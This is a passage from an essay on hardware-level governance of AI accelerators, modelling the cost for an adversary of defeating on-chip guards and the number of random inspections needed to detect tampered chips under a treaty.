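*Hardware-Level Governance* argues that tamper evidence is the right standard, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify what countries do with nuclear material. That standard seems right for verifying what accelerators have done, but not for enforcing rules on an adversary who tampers openly.

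Petrie and Aarne set the goal of making circumvention cost more than it is worth to most attackers, which doesn't require perfect security in either case.

### The cost per usable chip

A simple formula shows what drives that cost. Let w be the cost of labor and parts for each attempt, q the chance that an attempt destroys the chip, and V the chip's value. The attacker needs on average 1/(1 − q) attempts for each usable chip, and destroys q/(1 − q) chips along the way. The added cost per usable chip is therefore

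w/(1 − q) + qV/(1 − q) = (w + qV)/(1 − q)

The figures below are illustrative. They assume w = $3,000, slightly more than the Shenzhen workshop charges for a repair, and V = $30,000.

| Chance of destroying the chip | Chips needed per usable chip | Added cost per usable chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | $6,700 |
| 45% | 1.8 | $30,000 |
| 90% | 10 | $300,000 |

For a cluster of 2,048 accelerators, like the one that trained DeepSeek's V3, the total would be about $14 million at a 10% loss rate and $614 million at 90%. At 90%, the owner would also need to start with 20,480 accelerators. Destroying the chip when an attack goes wrong is a much stronger deterrent than making the work more expensive, since doubling w to $6,000 at a 10% loss rate adds only about $3,300 per chip.

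Instead of altering a guarded chip, an attacker might buy a smuggled one without a guard. Restricted servers have sold in China for five to six times the US price. If an attacker could buy guarded chips at the normal price and unguarded ones at five times that, altering guarded chips would save money as long as fewer than 78% were destroyed. A protection that destroys half the chips would slow the attacker down, but altering them would still be cheaper than buying unguarded ones.

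Keys add to the cost in one of two ways. If every pair has its own key, the attacker has to pay for each extraction, e, on top of the other work:

(w + e + qV)/(1 − q)

With e = $20,000 and q = 10%, the attack costs about $29,000 per usable chip. If all the chips share one secret, the attacker only has to extract it once. If this costs $5 million, 250 times as much as extracting an individual key, it adds only $500 per chip across 10,000 chips. The total would then be about $7,200 per chip, about a quarter of the cost with individual keys.

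Research, like extracting a shared secret, is a one-time cost, so the cost per chip falls as the attacker unlocks more chips. *Embedded Off-Switches* mainly considers a secret project with a budget of $1 billion, and aims to prevent attackers from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. That budget works out to $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips and $1,000 per chip for a million.

Time may limit the attacker more than money. Suppose the attacker has 20 specialized machines that each process one chip per day. Producing 2,048 usable chips would take about 16 weeks if 10% of attempts failed, but almost three years if 90% did, by which time the chips would be close to obsolete for frontier training.

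### What random inspections can find

A covert adversary also has to get altered accelerators past inspectors. If 10% of a large fleet shows signs of tampering and inspectors choose accelerators at random, each one has a 90% chance of being clean. The chance that 44 in a row are clean is

0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 1%

So 44 inspections have a 99% chance of finding at least one altered accelerator, whether the fleet has 10,000 or a million. This assumes that inspectors recognize every altered accelerator they inspect. If they recognize only half, they need about twice as many inspections.

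| Share of the fleet altered | Inspections needed if inspectors recognize every case | If they recognize half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 90 |
| 1% | 459 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 9,209 |

A cluster of 2,048 altered accelerators would be 10% of a fleet of about 20,000, but 0.2% of a fleet of a million. In the larger fleet, inspectors would need to check about 2,250 accelerators.

Inspectors might detect an altered accelerator by connecting it to an ordinary host, as evaluators would do with a new design. This test wouldn't reveal that an attacker had extracted a key, because the accelerator would be unmodified, so inspectors would also have to examine the guard and its enclosure.

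The inspectors must choose which accelerators to inspect, from a complete register, and treat missing ones as suspicious. Otherwise the owner could report every altered accelerator as lost. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that accelerators send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that inspectors would know where to look first.

Parts of an inspection system are starting to appear for other reasons. In December 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence verification software, and said it would send inspectors to their sites (Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). These visits are meant to catch illegal diversion of chips. To find a tampered guard processor, inspectors would need different training and more time per accelerator.

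Inspections are least useful against an owner who is still developing an attack. A state could practice on ten accelerators while keeping the rest compliant with the treaty, then leave the treaty and use the attack on the whole fleet. Inspectors would have to examine about 37,000 accelerators in a fleet of 100,000 to have a 99% chance of finding at least one of those ten.
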